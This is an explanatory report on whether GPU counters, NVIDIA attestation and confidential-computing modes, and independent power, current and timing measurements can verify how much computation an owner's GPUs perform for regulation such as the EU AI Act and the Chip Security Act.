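An inspector should ask for the signed attestation report rather than accept the GPU's "ready" state as proof of attestation. In CC-On, the driver accepts no work until someone marks the GPU as "ready", and NVIDIA describes this state as tracking whether the system has passed attestation. But a user can set it by hand, and in DevTools mode it is already set.

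### The conflict between privacy and metering

CC-On would be the best of the three modes for carrying a reading to a verifier if it didn't switch the counters off. Attestation covers the firmware and can cover the driver, and encryption prevents the host from altering the contents of messages between the two. Gu and colleagues found that the host could still see and change some information about the messages, such as their position in the queue, and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands. Even so, an owner would find it much harder to falsify a reading in CC-On than on an ordinary machine.

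A verifier that accepted DevTools as a compromise would have little more reason to believe the counters than in CC-Off, because DevTools switches off protections that keep the host away from the GPU. The signed report would still identify the chip and its firmware, but the verifier would have to overlook the mismatch caused by the mode.

DevTools could be more useful for calibration. Suppose a tenant ran a small sample of its training job in DevTools mode and an auditor measured 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per training step. If the tenant then ran 500,000 steps in CC-On, the total would be about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The auditor would have to rely on the tenant for the number of steps and would need some assurance that the sample matched the real job.

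Privacy and metering conflict partly because the counters are so detailed. Coarser and less frequent readings reveal much less, as the 2018 researchers found with readings of free memory. A single total per chip per month would reveal how much a tenant had computed, which may be commercially sensitive, but very little about the model or the data. A GPU could in principle keep such a total while hiding everything else, but NVIDIA's modes turn all the counters on or off together.

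Confidential mode also slows GPUs only slightly, at least when they are running a finished model. NVIDIA measured how fast a language model with 397 billion parameters produced text on a server with Blackwell Ultra chips. CC-On reduced the output per GPU by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on the number of simultaneous requests and the length of the input. The slowdown is small enough that many operators might turn the mode on just to protect their customers or their own models.

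A regulator who relied on profiling counters would then find fewer machines that could supply readings. Missing readings from a CC-On machine would not suggest that the owner was hiding anything, but an owner who wanted to avoid metering could use the same setting. A rule requiring counter readings would force the owner to turn confidential mode off, and tenants would lose the protection it gives them.

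Confidential mode also weakens a cloud provider's ability to check its tenants. In CC-On, the driver and the tools that depend on it run inside the tenant's virtual machine, where the provider cannot see them.

Researchers with physical access to a machine have broken its confidential-computing protections, and Nertney and Mandakolathur say that NVIDIA's design does not cover sophisticated physical attacks. This exclusion matters more to a verifier than to most tenants, because an owner under inspection may have the machine in its own building and a strong motive to tamper with it.

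### Newer chips and the telemetry that remains

Nertney and Mandakolathur's paper, which NVIDIA updated for Blackwell in August 2025, describes the counters as disabled in full CC-On mode and available in DevTools mode on both the H100 and Blackwell. Blackwell has made confidential mode more practical for large jobs. In August 2025, NVIDIA's release notes still limited a confidential virtual machine to one Blackwell GPU, but NVIDIA now offers the mode across up to eight, with encryption on the NVLink connections between them.

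Hopper has a separate mode for eight GPUs, called Protected PCIe, which encrypts traffic between the host and the GPUs but not traffic between GPUs. NVIDIA does not support Nsight or similar profiling tools in that mode either.

This is less certain for Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Rubin among the platforms with confidential computing, and NVIDIA extends the protection across a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs. The reason for disabling the counters applies just as much to these chips, so they probably disable them too. A regulator writing a rule for Rubin machines should first get NVIDIA to confirm that they do.

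Some management telemetry survives in confidential mode, but the owner and the tenant can access different parts of it. The owner can still use the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the server's motherboard for managing the machine remotely. On an ordinary server, this controller can report GPU temperatures, inventory and performance counters. In confidential mode, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the GPU closes any path that could reach the tenant's data and limits the others to anonymous information about the card's health. They do not list the remaining readings. Temperature would fit that description, but a detailed utilization record might not.

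The tenant has the driver and NVML inside its virtual machine, and uses NVML to collect the GPU's certificate and measurements. GPM readings also come through NVML, but they depend on performance counters, so they should stop working in CC-On. An inspector should therefore test each reading separately rather than assume that NVML provides all its usual metrics.

A tenant's program can still time its own work. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes list the usual CUDA timing functions as unsupported in confidential mode, but FlashInfer, a library for running language models, now uses the GPU's global timer instead. A cooperative tenant could use such timings to estimate how much computation it did, although a verifier would have to trust the tenant's program to report the timings correctly.

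### Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA has also begun to offer attestation as part of ordinary monitoring. Its Fleet Intelligence service, which became generally available in 2026, is free and voluntary. It collects telemetry from a customer's GPUs and displays it on a dashboard. When NVIDIA announced the service, it stressed that customers would install the software themselves and that its GPUs had no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors.

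The customer installs an agent, a small monitoring program, on each server. The agent is open source, so customers can inspect what it collects, and read-only, so it does not change the server's configuration. It uses DCGM and GPUd, another open-source tool, to gather readings such as power, temperature, utilization and errors, then sends them to NVIDIA's cloud service. The service supports Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but NVIDIA offers attestation only on the last two.

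On those chips, the agent also obtains the GPU's signed measurements and sends them to the Remote Attestation Service, which compares them with NVIDIA's reference values and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand, and the result appears on the customer's dashboard. A verifier with access to these results would have a more regular record than a single attestation at start-up provides.

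NVIDIA describes the signature as covering only the measurements. The telemetry passes separately through DCGM, GPUd and the agent, which all run on the owner's host, and NVIDIA does not mention the GPU signing any of those readings. The dashboard could therefore show a genuine pass for a GPU's firmware next to a false utilization figure. As with the driver, publishing the agent's source code does not show which version the owner is running.

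Fleet Intelligence may still ease the conflict between attestation and counters. In a conference abstract, Nertney and Gilson (2026), two NVIDIA engineers, listed it among the "new modes" to which the company is extending attestation, which suggests that it does not require CC-On. If so, a Blackwell GPU could attest which firmware it was running while its counters were working. The verifier could then trust the second layer, but still could not trust the readings.

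The service could also help a verifier without signed telemetry, because NVIDIA receives the readings in near real time. If NVIDIA kept its own copy and gave the verifier access to it, that would guard against later changes to the readings. A report that the owner downloaded and passed on would not have this protection. NVIDIA's first announcement described the telemetry as managed and customizable by the customer, so the verifier would have to establish what the owner could remove or leave out.

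Second, every attested GPU has its own fused key. If 1,000 different keys pass attestation, at least 1,000 genuine GPUs exist, which is stronger evidence than a list of serial numbers typed by the owner. But the service cannot count GPUs on servers where the owner never installed the agent.

The keys also do not prove where the GPUs are. Nertney and Gilson list relay and substitution attacks among the open problems for attestation. In a relay attack, one device passes on a genuine answer from another, so a valid signature might come from a different GPU from the one that produced the accompanying telemetry. NVIDIA and its partners would need a reliable way to bind the GPU to the rest of its server before a verifier could treat the signature and the telemetry as evidence about the same machine.

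## Checking readings against measurements the owner does not control

A verifier can learn a good deal from accurate GPU readings, including roughly how large a model is and whether a GPU is training one, but even the best analysis will give the wrong answer if the owner has falsified the readings. The verifier therefore needs to compare them with measurements that do not depend on the owner's software. Researchers have studied the electricity a data centre draws, the current in a single GPU's power cable, and the time a GPU takes to complete a calculation that the verifier sets.

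### What true readings reveal

*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used profiling counters to check the size of a language model without examining the model itself. A model's dimensions determine how much arithmetic its matrix multiplications need and how much data they load, and the counters record both. The published code, sept-usc's *Wave*, uses Nsight Compute to collect the counts while the model generates two tokens (short pieces of text), then searches for model dimensions that could have produced those counts.

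A customer who pays a cloud provider for a large model could use this method to check that the provider is not substituting a smaller one. The software looks for a model below the promised size that fits the counts, and finding one casts doubt on the promise. A regulator could use the same approach to enforce a maximum size. To test for false alarms and missed violations, the team set each limit 25% below the model's true size and then 25% above it. The minimum-size tests used GPT-2, Llama and Qwen models on RTX 4090, RTX 5080 and H100 GPUs. The maximum-size tests used 14 versions of one set of dimensions, 13 of which the team had altered to try to evade the limit.

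Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, report that Wave used 24 counters and was 87% to 93% accurate. They describe its task as telling families of inference workloads apart (inference is running a finished model), so those figures may not apply to the size limits. They put its overhead at 1,200% to 5,300%, which would lengthen a one-second reply to between 13 and 54 seconds. A verifier could accept that for an occasional spot check but not for continuous monitoring. The method would also fail on an H100 in CC-On mode, which disables the counters it needs.

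Rahman and Tajdari used only NVML, which slows the GPU so little that they could not measure the effect. Once a second, they recorded nine signals: GPU utilization, memory utilization, memory in use, power, temperature, the clock speeds of the multiprocessors and the memory, and PCIe traffic in each direction. They collected 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training runs, 352 were inference runs, and the rest included scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and video processing.

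They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, to judge from 30 seconds of readings whether a GPU was training a model. It was right 98.2% of the time across the whole collection, which included 421 disguised training runs. The classifier had generally been trained on other runs with the same disguise.

The classifier also wrongly flagged about 3.1% of the cases without training. At that rate, a GPU that never trained anything would trigger about 88 false alarms a day across its 2,880 half-minute windows. The errors probably cluster in a few programs that resemble training, so most GPUs would trigger fewer false alarms and some would trigger many more. A verifier would have to combine evidence from many windows, or require a higher probability of training before acting.

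The classifier worked well on unfamiliar hardware as long as it had been trained on a range of chips. When Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, its accuracy was above 99% every time. A classifier trained on a single consumer GPU often did worse than chance on data-centre chips.

The classifier was less reliable on unfamiliar disguises. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari devised 20 families of disguise and improved the classifier in response to each batch. They then trained it on all but one family and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for every family, and it detected 92.2% on average. For training runs spread over several GPUs, which matter most for large models, it detected at least 99.6%. The lowest results, between 43% and 87%, came from disguises designed with full knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier. Once the classifier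 had seen examples of those disguises, it detected all of them. A verifier should therefore keep the classifier secret and expect a new disguise to work better the first time than later. The largest machines in the study had eight GPUs, so the figures for a cluster of thousands could differ.

Rahman and Tajdari argue that physics gives the verifier an advantage, because training on a token takes about three times as much computation as inference on it. But NVML does not report how many tokens a GPU has processed, and a GPU can run at high power during either training or inference. So the classifier has to rely on less direct signs, such as how power and memory use vary together.

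All these results depend on the readings being true. That is a reasonable assumption when a cloud provider checks a tenant. Rahman and Tajdari state that, when the hardware's owner is being checked, their result holds only if the owner cannot stop the collection, alter the values or feed in invented ones, which would require protections built into the hardware. *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares a program's counters with a recording of a trusted run to detect whether another user of the GPU has hijacked the program. It also assumes that nobody can tamper with the counter hardware or its data.

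These methods could therefore expose a tenant who describes training as inference, but not an owner who supplies false readings.

Their study did include one measurement from outside the computer. For 49 workloads on a desktop machine, they checked NVML's power readings against a smart plug's. A verifier could make the same kind of comparison for a whole data centre by installing its own meter on the power supply.

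### Looking for training in a building's power supply

In a large training run, the GPUs compute together at high power, then draw about 30% less while they exchange results, and they repeat this cycle roughly once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed a way to detect this cycle in the total power that a facility draws. The method would use a meter that the verifier owns and seals against tampering, instead of readings from the GPUs.

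The rhythm drifts, because every cycle has to wait for the slowest GPU and conditions change during a run. A test for one fixed frequency soon loses it. The team instead used a tracking method from sonar and gravitational-wave research, which works on five minutes of power readings at a time:

1. Divide the recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. In each frame, measure how strongly the power fluctuates at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. Divide each result by the frame's median and take the logarithm.
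3. Find the path through the frames, one frequency per frame, with the highest total. Subtract one point for every step up or down in frequency between frames.
4. Divide the total by the number of frames, and raise an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold.

Real training produces a strong fluctuation that moves slowly, so some path follows it and scores highly. Inference also fluctuates, but without a steady rhythm for a path to follow. Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold at about 0.91, so that 1% of recordings without a large training run would cause a false alarm. One of their inference examples scored 0.73.

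In simulations, the method detected every training run when the drift was small or moderate, and 96% of runs at the largest drift tested. The better of two fixed-frequency tests detected 98% of runs with no drift and 23% with moderate drift.

The meter can be fairly simple. It has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second, or about 3.4 a second if it filters out fast fluctuations. Detection fell to 33% at one reading a second, so DCGM's default rate would be too slow for this method even if its power readings were trustworthy.

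Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways an operator might change a training run's schedule to hide its rhythm. The method still detected at least 95% of runs in 43 of the 46 settings they tried. A variant they tested separately was the most effective, hiding training in 73% of five-minute recordings.

But a large training run lasts for days or months, so the verifier can combine evidence from many recordings. For each recording, the team calculated *p*, roughly the share of training-free recordings that score at least as high, and they kept a running product of 1/(2√*p*). A recording with a *p* of 0.01 multiplies the product by 5, a *p* of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a *p* of 1 halves it. The alarm sounds when the product passes 1,000. Over 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, it sounded three times.

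With this test, the verifier caught 87% of the best-hidden runs within a day. Watching for longer would not catch most of the others, because the evidence from those runs did not grow on average. In an experiment with a small language model, an operator hiding a run needed 93% more computation to train the model equally well, or 81% more after adjusting the training settings. Nobody has measured the extra computation needed for a large model.

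The main weakness is that every power recording was simulated. The simulated training draws on published measurements, but the team built the simulated inference themselves and have not compared it with a real data centre. Real inference may be more rhythmic than they assumed. They point out that large batches of offline inference can cycle like training, and they found that an A100's power management produces its own slow oscillation. A verifier would need recordings from the facility at times when it was certainly not training anything, and an owner might be unable to prove when those times were.

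The position of the meter also matters. Data centres may install energy storage to protect the grid from sudden changes in demand, and the storage can also remove the rhythm before it reaches the meter. The verifier would then need a meter between the storage and the GPUs, or one on the storage itself.

This method would probably expose a false report if the counters showed only inference, or an idle cluster, during a large synchronised training run. It would not catch an owner who reported training but understated the amount or named the wrong model. It would also miss small runs, because the simulated data centre always had four of them in the background, each using about 1% of the peak power, and the threshold is set so that they count as normal.

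### How much work an energy total can hide

A meter also records how much energy the facility has used. Every operation takes energy, so a verifier might hope to convert the total into a number of operations. Kimpson and colleagues examined this in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* and found that the conversion is very imprecise. They divide the energy into three parts:

energy used = (reported operations × energy per reported operation) + (hidden operations × energy per hidden operation) + overhead

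The verifier knows the total and the number of reported operations. The energy per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, and the overhead varies with the state of the chip. On an A100, 16-bit operations took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules each (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule). If the verifier could not confirm the number format, the range would be 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules. Overhead ranged from 59.8 to 101.0 watts.

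Suppose an owner's counters report that an A100 spent an hour doing 16-bit arithmetic at an average of 30% of its peak speed. The peak is 312 trillion operations per second, so the report amounts to 0.30 × 312 trillion × 3,600 seconds, or about 3.4 × 10¹⁷ operations. The energy for that hour should fall within these limits:

| | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Reported arithmetic | 0.103 kWh | 0.205 kWh |
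| Overhead | 0.060 kWh | 0.101 kWh |
| Total | 0.163 kWh | 0.306 kWh |

If the verifier's meter showed 0.35 kWh, the reported work could not account for all of it. The GPU must have done something else, or the meter must also have measured other equipment. If the meter showed 0.10 kWh, the report would overstate the work done, because even the least energy-intensive version of the reported arithmetic needs slightly more than that.

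A reading of 0.30 kWh would be consistent with an honest report but would not rule out hidden work. If the reported arithmetic and the overhead both used their minimum energy, 0.137 kWh (about 494,000 joules) would be left over. The least energy-intensive hidden 16-bit operations in the study used 0.76 picojoules each, so the remainder could power about 6.5 × 10¹⁷ of them, nearly twice the reported amount. The GPU would also have had time to do them, since the report accounts for only 30% of its capacity.

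That limit is generous to a cheat, because the operations that used 0.76 picojoules each did no useful work. When Kimpson and colleagues ran part of a real language model in 8-bit arithmetic, each operation used at least 2.53 picojoules. At that rate, the same energy would be enough for about 2.0 × 10¹⁷ operations, or 58% of the reported amount.

Kimpson and colleagues express the worst case, the most hidden work the meter could fail to rule out, as a share of the operations the GPU could perform over the whole period at its peak speed in the reported format. With 16-bit work reported and 8-bit work hidden, the limit is 1.16. It can exceed 1 because an A100 does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit. This worst case occurs when the reported work takes up 42% of the GPU's capacity. With less reported work, there is less uncertainty about energy use to conceal hidden work, and with more,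 the GPU has less spare time to do it. If the hidden work also had to use 16-bit arithmetic, the limit would be 0.66.

These limits assume that everything favours the cheat at once, which may be impossible in practice. To find out how much a cheat could actually hide, the team ran pairs of workloads that used the same total energy, one honest and one with hidden work. Hidden work using up to 0.41 of the GPU's capacity passed the energy test. The worst case for this GPU therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

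A verifier with more information could reduce the limit. Each row of the table adds a condition to those above it:

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Limit on hidden work |
|---|---|
| The number format of the reported work | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the reported work, from running it again at the same clock speed and with its data in the same part of memory | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much energy as the language-model work in the tests | 0.071 |
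| The GPU was never in its coldest idle state | 0.059 |

The second row is not yet achievable. Rerunning the work helps only if the verifier knows the original clock speed, because voltage changes with it. Otherwise, the limit stays at about 1. NVML reports the clock speed, but through the owner's software, and no method of measuring it from outside is ready for use. The last two rows depend on assumptions about the cheat's behaviour, which the meter cannot confirm.

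The figures also come from a single GPU model, and the team read the energy from NVML in a laboratory instead of using an outside meter. The team does not offer a version for a whole facility, where an owner could also choose how to divide the work among many GPUs.

An energy total would expose a counter report that left out a large amount of work or included far more work than the energy could support. It would miss smaller omissions, as well as reports that gave the right number of operations but misstated their purpose.

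### Measuring the current to a single GPU

A probe close to the chip can record much faster changes in power than a meter for a whole building. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped one around the power cable of an H200 GPU. The probe senses the magnetic field around the cable, so it needs no electrical connection to the GPU and no software on the host. They took 10 million readings a second for five seconds at a time.

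They made 930 recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle GPU. For each model, they recorded inference and three kinds of training. A classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models it had not seen.

The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the program updated the model's weights, a step spent mostly waiting for memory. Inference has no such step. Accuracy hardly changed when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256, so their full sampling rate was unnecessary. The reduced rate was still about 39,000 readings a second, compared with one a second in Rahman and Tajdari's study.

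Gargiulo and Kulp made another 680 recordings of training that they had disguised as inference in four ways. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It detected at least 99% of the recordings for three disguises and 48% to 88% for the fourth. Adding a rule based on the dip in power raised detection of the fourth to at least 98%. They set the rule's threshold to cause no false alarms in their own recordings, so it might cause some with unfamiliar programs. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

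They compare these results with Rahman and Tajdari's but cite 98.2% as the telemetry classifier's average on unfamiliar disguises, when the right figure for that comparison is 92.2%. The two studies also used different disguises and hardware, so they do not show how much of the improvement comes from the probe.

The experiment favoured the verifier because every training recording contained at least one complete weight update, and the researchers had chosen some of the settings to ensure this. A run that updated its weights less often might show no dip within five seconds, so a verifier would have to record for longer. The researchers also tested only one H200 and models of up to 21 billion parameters.

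The probe would expose a counter report that described a training GPU as idle or running inference. It could not check the amount of work, because it cannot measure a steady current, only changes in current. It would also miss work on any GPU without a probe. An inspector would need access inside the data centre, tamper protection for each probe and, according to Gargiulo and Kulp, probably a continuous presence on site. A building meter needs far less access, but it cannot show which GPU is doing the training.

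### Timing a GPU's answers

In Monfared and colleagues' approach, the verifier sends the GPU a calculation, checks the answer and times the reply with its own clock, so it does not have to trust any counter. If another program is using the GPU, the answer should arrive late.

They consider four settings, which differ in how much of the machine the verifier can trust:

| Host | GPU | What the verifier gains |
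|---|---|---|
| Untrusted | Untrusted | Only the answers and their timing |
| Untrusted, apart from a protected enclave | Untrusted | The enclave can create the challenges and record the answers |
| Confidential computing | Confidential computing | Protected data and some protected telemetry, but no reliable account of how much work the GPU did |
| Trusted | Untrusted | The host can issue the challenges and time the answers |

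For the top row, they built four kinds of challenge, each of which puts pressure on a different part of the GPU:

- **Search puzzle.** The GPU tries many inputs until it finds one whose hash falls below a target. This occupies the general-purpose circuits and some of the memory.
- **Matrix multiplication.** The GPU multiplies large matrices on its dedicated circuits for that work. The verifier can check the product with a few random tests, which is much cheaper than repeating the multiplication.
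- **Sequential calculation.** Each step needs the result of the one before it, so extra circuits cannot shorten the chain.
- **Memory test.** The verifier fills part of the GPU's memory with random data, which the owner cannot compress. At an unpredictable moment, it asks for a hash that depends on reading that data.

The memory test works because a GPU reads its own memory much faster than it can fetch data from the host. If the owner had moved the data elsewhere to make room for a model, bringing back 10 gigabytes over a connection that carries 50 gigabytes a second would add about a fifth of a second. The verifier can detect that delay only if the network delay between it and the GPU varies by less than that amount. Monfared and colleagues also recorded the time the GPU itself spent on the calculation, but a remote verifier would have to get that figure from the owner's software.

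The first results came from a T4, an older and much smaller data-centre GPU. The search puzzle ran alone, then alongside a language model that used about 2 gigabytes of memory, and then alongside one that used about 9 gigabytes. The answers took longer with the smaller model and longest with the larger one.

A single slow answer to a search puzzle is weak evidence of a slowdown, because the time needed to find a solution depends partly on luck. The times follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. A verifier would need about 400 answers to detect a 10% slowdown with reasonable confidence, since the uncertainty of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of answers. The sequential calculation gave much steadier times and would need fewer repetitions. But it uses the GPU continuously, whereas the memory test can run at random intervals and leave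 the GPU free in between.

These challenges could expose a false report that a GPU was idle or its memory empty. The memory test would suit GPUs that an owner had promised to leave unused. The verifier could fill most of the memory with random data, leaving no room for a large model, and periodically check that the data was still there.

The challenges would reveal much less about a GPU that the owner admits is busy. A late answer suggests that other work was competing with the challenge, but it doesn't show whether that work was training or inference, and a slow network can also delay the answer. The challenges also cannot measure how much work the GPU did over a month. Monfared and colleagues describe the results as indicators of use and do not claim they are proof.

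The verifier also cannot be sure which GPU answered. Monfared and colleagues propose a fingerprint based on small rounding differences in arithmetic, which vary between GPU models. It could reveal that a different type of chip had done the calculation, but two H100s would have the same fingerprint. A correct answer that arrived on time would therefore show that some H100 was free to do the work, but it might not be the one whose counters the owner had reported.

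## Deciding what a counter reading is worth as regulatory evidence

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if more than 10²⁵ FLOP went into training it. Its developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents. The developer estimates the computation itself, and the European Commission's guidelines (2025) allow any method of estimation and do not require counter readings.

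### How the EU counts training compute

The guidelines describe two common methods. The hardware-based method multiplies four numbers:

training compute = number of GPUs × seconds of use × peak speed of each GPU × average utilization

The architecture-based method works from the model instead. For a large language model in which every parameter (an adjustable number in the model) helps to process every token, the formula is:

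training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Training on a token takes about two operations per parameter on the forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, and about four more per parameter on the backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters.

The estimate has to be accurate to within 30%, but only in the developer's "best judgement". The Commission also expects the developer to document its assumptions and uncertainties.

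In the hardware formula, utilization must mean the share of the GPU's peak arithmetic speed that the program achieved. The guidelines specify no tool or metric for measuring it. The utilization figure in nvidia-smi would be close to 100% for most of a training run, so a developer who used it would greatly overestimate the total. Tensor activity is a closer measure if the developer corrects it for clock speed.

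A developer can also calculate utilization without a counter, by measuring how many tokens the cluster processes per second and calculating how much arithmetic those tokens require. The hardware formula then gives the same answer as the architecture formula, so their agreement is not evidence that either is right.

Even a perfect count of operations could differ from the legal total. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. The chip performs these extra operations, but the Commission leaves them out. If a developer repeated the whole forward pass, the chip would perform eight operations per parameter and token instead of six. A true count of 1.2 × 10²⁵ would then correspond to a legal total of 9 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold.

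The Commission also counts the computation a developer uses to generate private training data with a finished model, even for data the developer throws away. A classifier could correctly identify this work as inference, but it would still belong in the training total. Evaluations and failed experiments do not count. To convert a counter total into a legal one, a regulator therefore has to know the purpose of each job, which no counter records.

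European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the Commission has not yet requested technical standards for general-purpose models. There is therefore no official European standard for measuring utilization.

The threshold may also change. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. Ansari cites *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, which recommends raising it to 10²⁶. Counters matter most for runs close to the threshold, because a model far above it does not need a precise measurement.

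### Ten thousand GPUs for 60 days

Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 H100s for 60 days:

- 10,000 GPUs × 60 days × 86,400 seconds = about 5.18 × 10¹⁰ GPU-seconds.
- At the 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second, that would be about 5.13 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
- At 40% utilization, the total is about 2.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the EU threshold.
- Below about 19.5% utilization, the total falls under 10²⁵ FLOP.

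The Commission's 30% margin would not justify reporting this run as below the threshold, since even the lowest total within the margin is 1.44 × 10²⁵. The margin matters more for less busy clusters, where a developer who honestly estimated utilization at any value between about 15% and 28% could not be sure whether the run was above the threshold.

The table shows how far each factor would have to fall, with the others unchanged, to bring the total down to 10²⁵.

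| Factor | Value in the example | Value at the threshold | What a verifier can check without the owner's software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of GPUs | 10,000 | 4,876 | Purchase records and a count on site |
| Time | 60 days | 29.3 days | Electricity records, or a cloud provider's invoices |
| Peak speed | 989 trillion per second | 482 trillion per second | The chip's published specification, but not the number format |
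| Utilization | 40% | 19.5% | Very little; power measurements give a wide range |

An owner who understated the total by undercounting GPUs would have to conceal more than 5,000 of them. One who concealed half the running time would have to explain a month of electricity use. Utilization leaves no physical trace that an outsider can easily measure, so an estimate of it depends mainly on the owner's software.

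Peak speed also depends partly on the owner, because it roughly doubles if the developer uses 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic. The Commission counts operations in every format equally, so if the matrix circuits ran at 15% of peak speed, the total would be about 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic and 1.5 × 10²⁵ in 8-bit. A verifier who trusted the 15% reading but had the format wrong would put the run on the wrong side of the threshold.

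The number of GPUs and the length of a run are sometimes enough to show that the run stayed below the threshold. At the 16-bit peak, this cluster would need 11.7 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, or about half that in 8-bit arithmetic, so a five-day run could not have reached it. For the 60-day run, however, the verifier would know only that the total was no more than 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about twice that if the developer used 8-bit arithmetic.

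A regulator could shift this uncertainty onto the developer by writing a default utilization figure into the rule. The current guidelines contain no such default, though the Commission assumes 50% utilization in its worked examples. If it applied that figure to any developer who could not support a lower one, the example run would count as about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer would then have a reason to keep good counter records and make them easy to verify.

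### The Chip Security Act

The United States had a federal reporting rule based on computation. Executive Order 14110 (2023) covered training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and clusters with fast networking capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. The cluster in the example can perform about 10¹⁹ operations per second, so neither part of the rule would have applied to it. Another executive order revoked the rule in January 2025.

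The Chip Security Act, now before Congress, deals with smuggling. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). A later version, dated 28 June, comes from Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, a proposed addition to the annual defence bill. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-centre chips that leave the country. The mechanism has to reveal whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, and the options are:

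- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic statements from a trusted company that it still has all its chips
- location checks by a trusted server, using secure software or firmware
- any other mechanism that Commerce finds reliable enough

The "attestations" in the bill are company statements made by a person, not a chip. The bill does not require anyone to measure how much a chip computes. It also does not direct Commerce to require kill switches, or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware, and it does not apply to chips in the United States.

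A server can check a chip's location without trusting the owner by sending a challenge and timing the chip's signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within one millisecond means the chip is less than 150 kilometres away. The owner could make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but could not make it seem closer as long as only that chip can sign. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The check does not show how busy the chip was last month.

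The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, has publicly called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they had put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not comment. He also plans a stricter bill, under which an advanced GPU would need a licence to operate.

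The Act would help a regulator who wants to measure computation mainly by improving information about the number of GPUs. Commerce could keep a record of each exported chip's location and user, although the bill does not require it to. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, argues that the record should be compulsory because it could help verify a future treaty. Rehman also objects that the audits are only "periodic", which would let an owner move chips before an expected visit.

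By mid-November 2026, negotiators were still discussing the Act as part of the defence bill, and Rehman expected a final text in December.

### Three ways to get better evidence

The cheapest proposal is to adapt the counters that GPUs already have. Ansari summarises a 2024 RAND analysis that suggested adding logic to the H100's counters so that a licence could set a maximum. RAND also described a scheme that would cut a GPU to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expired.

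The best argument for adapting counters is speed. Ansari cites an estimate that purpose-built metering would take five and a half to eight years to develop and spread, and developers will train many models on chips without it in that time. Companies under a domestic regulator would also be fairly mild adversaries. Ansari expects commercial firms to attack metering mostly through software, and signed firmware can in principle stop much of that.

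Ansari therefore recommends adapted counters for near-term domestic regulation, where cloud providers cooperate, but considers them the weakest option against an adversary. Even domestic use would require NVIDIA to make the chips sign their readings.

Supporters of new hardware would rather build a meter that an adversary cannot easily reach. The best-known design is flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), which Petrie, Aarne and colleagues proposed in 2025. It puts a guarantee processor in a tamper-proof enclosure.

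Besides counting, a flexHEG could record which data a developer used and support a claim that certain operations did not take place. Its designers recommend open-source security components so that rival governments could inspect the design instead of trusting the manufacturer. A GPU's existing counters give a treaty partner who distrusts NVIDIA no comparable assurance.

No working prototype exists. Ansari points out that nobody has established how much the guarantee processor would slow the chip, and that a single enclosure is a single point of failure. The designers expect to compromise on security in early versions. Governments may also reject foreign hardware that can restrict their computers, even if it works perfectly.

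An alternative design by Petrie would spread 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with about 40,000 transistors. Together they would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari doubts that blocks this small would have room for protection against an attacker who measures their power use or disturbs their voltage.

The third approach relies mainly on measurement outside the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six layers of verification, of which the chip's built-in features are only one. The others include separate monitoring devices and information from staff, such as whistleblowers.

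A verifier can own an outside instrument, and can build, seal and replace it. The instrument needs no cooperation from NVIDIA, and it can work with chips already in use and with chips from any manufacturer, including a Chinese one that would never install an American meter. Ansari rates physical inspection and basic power monitoring as possible now.

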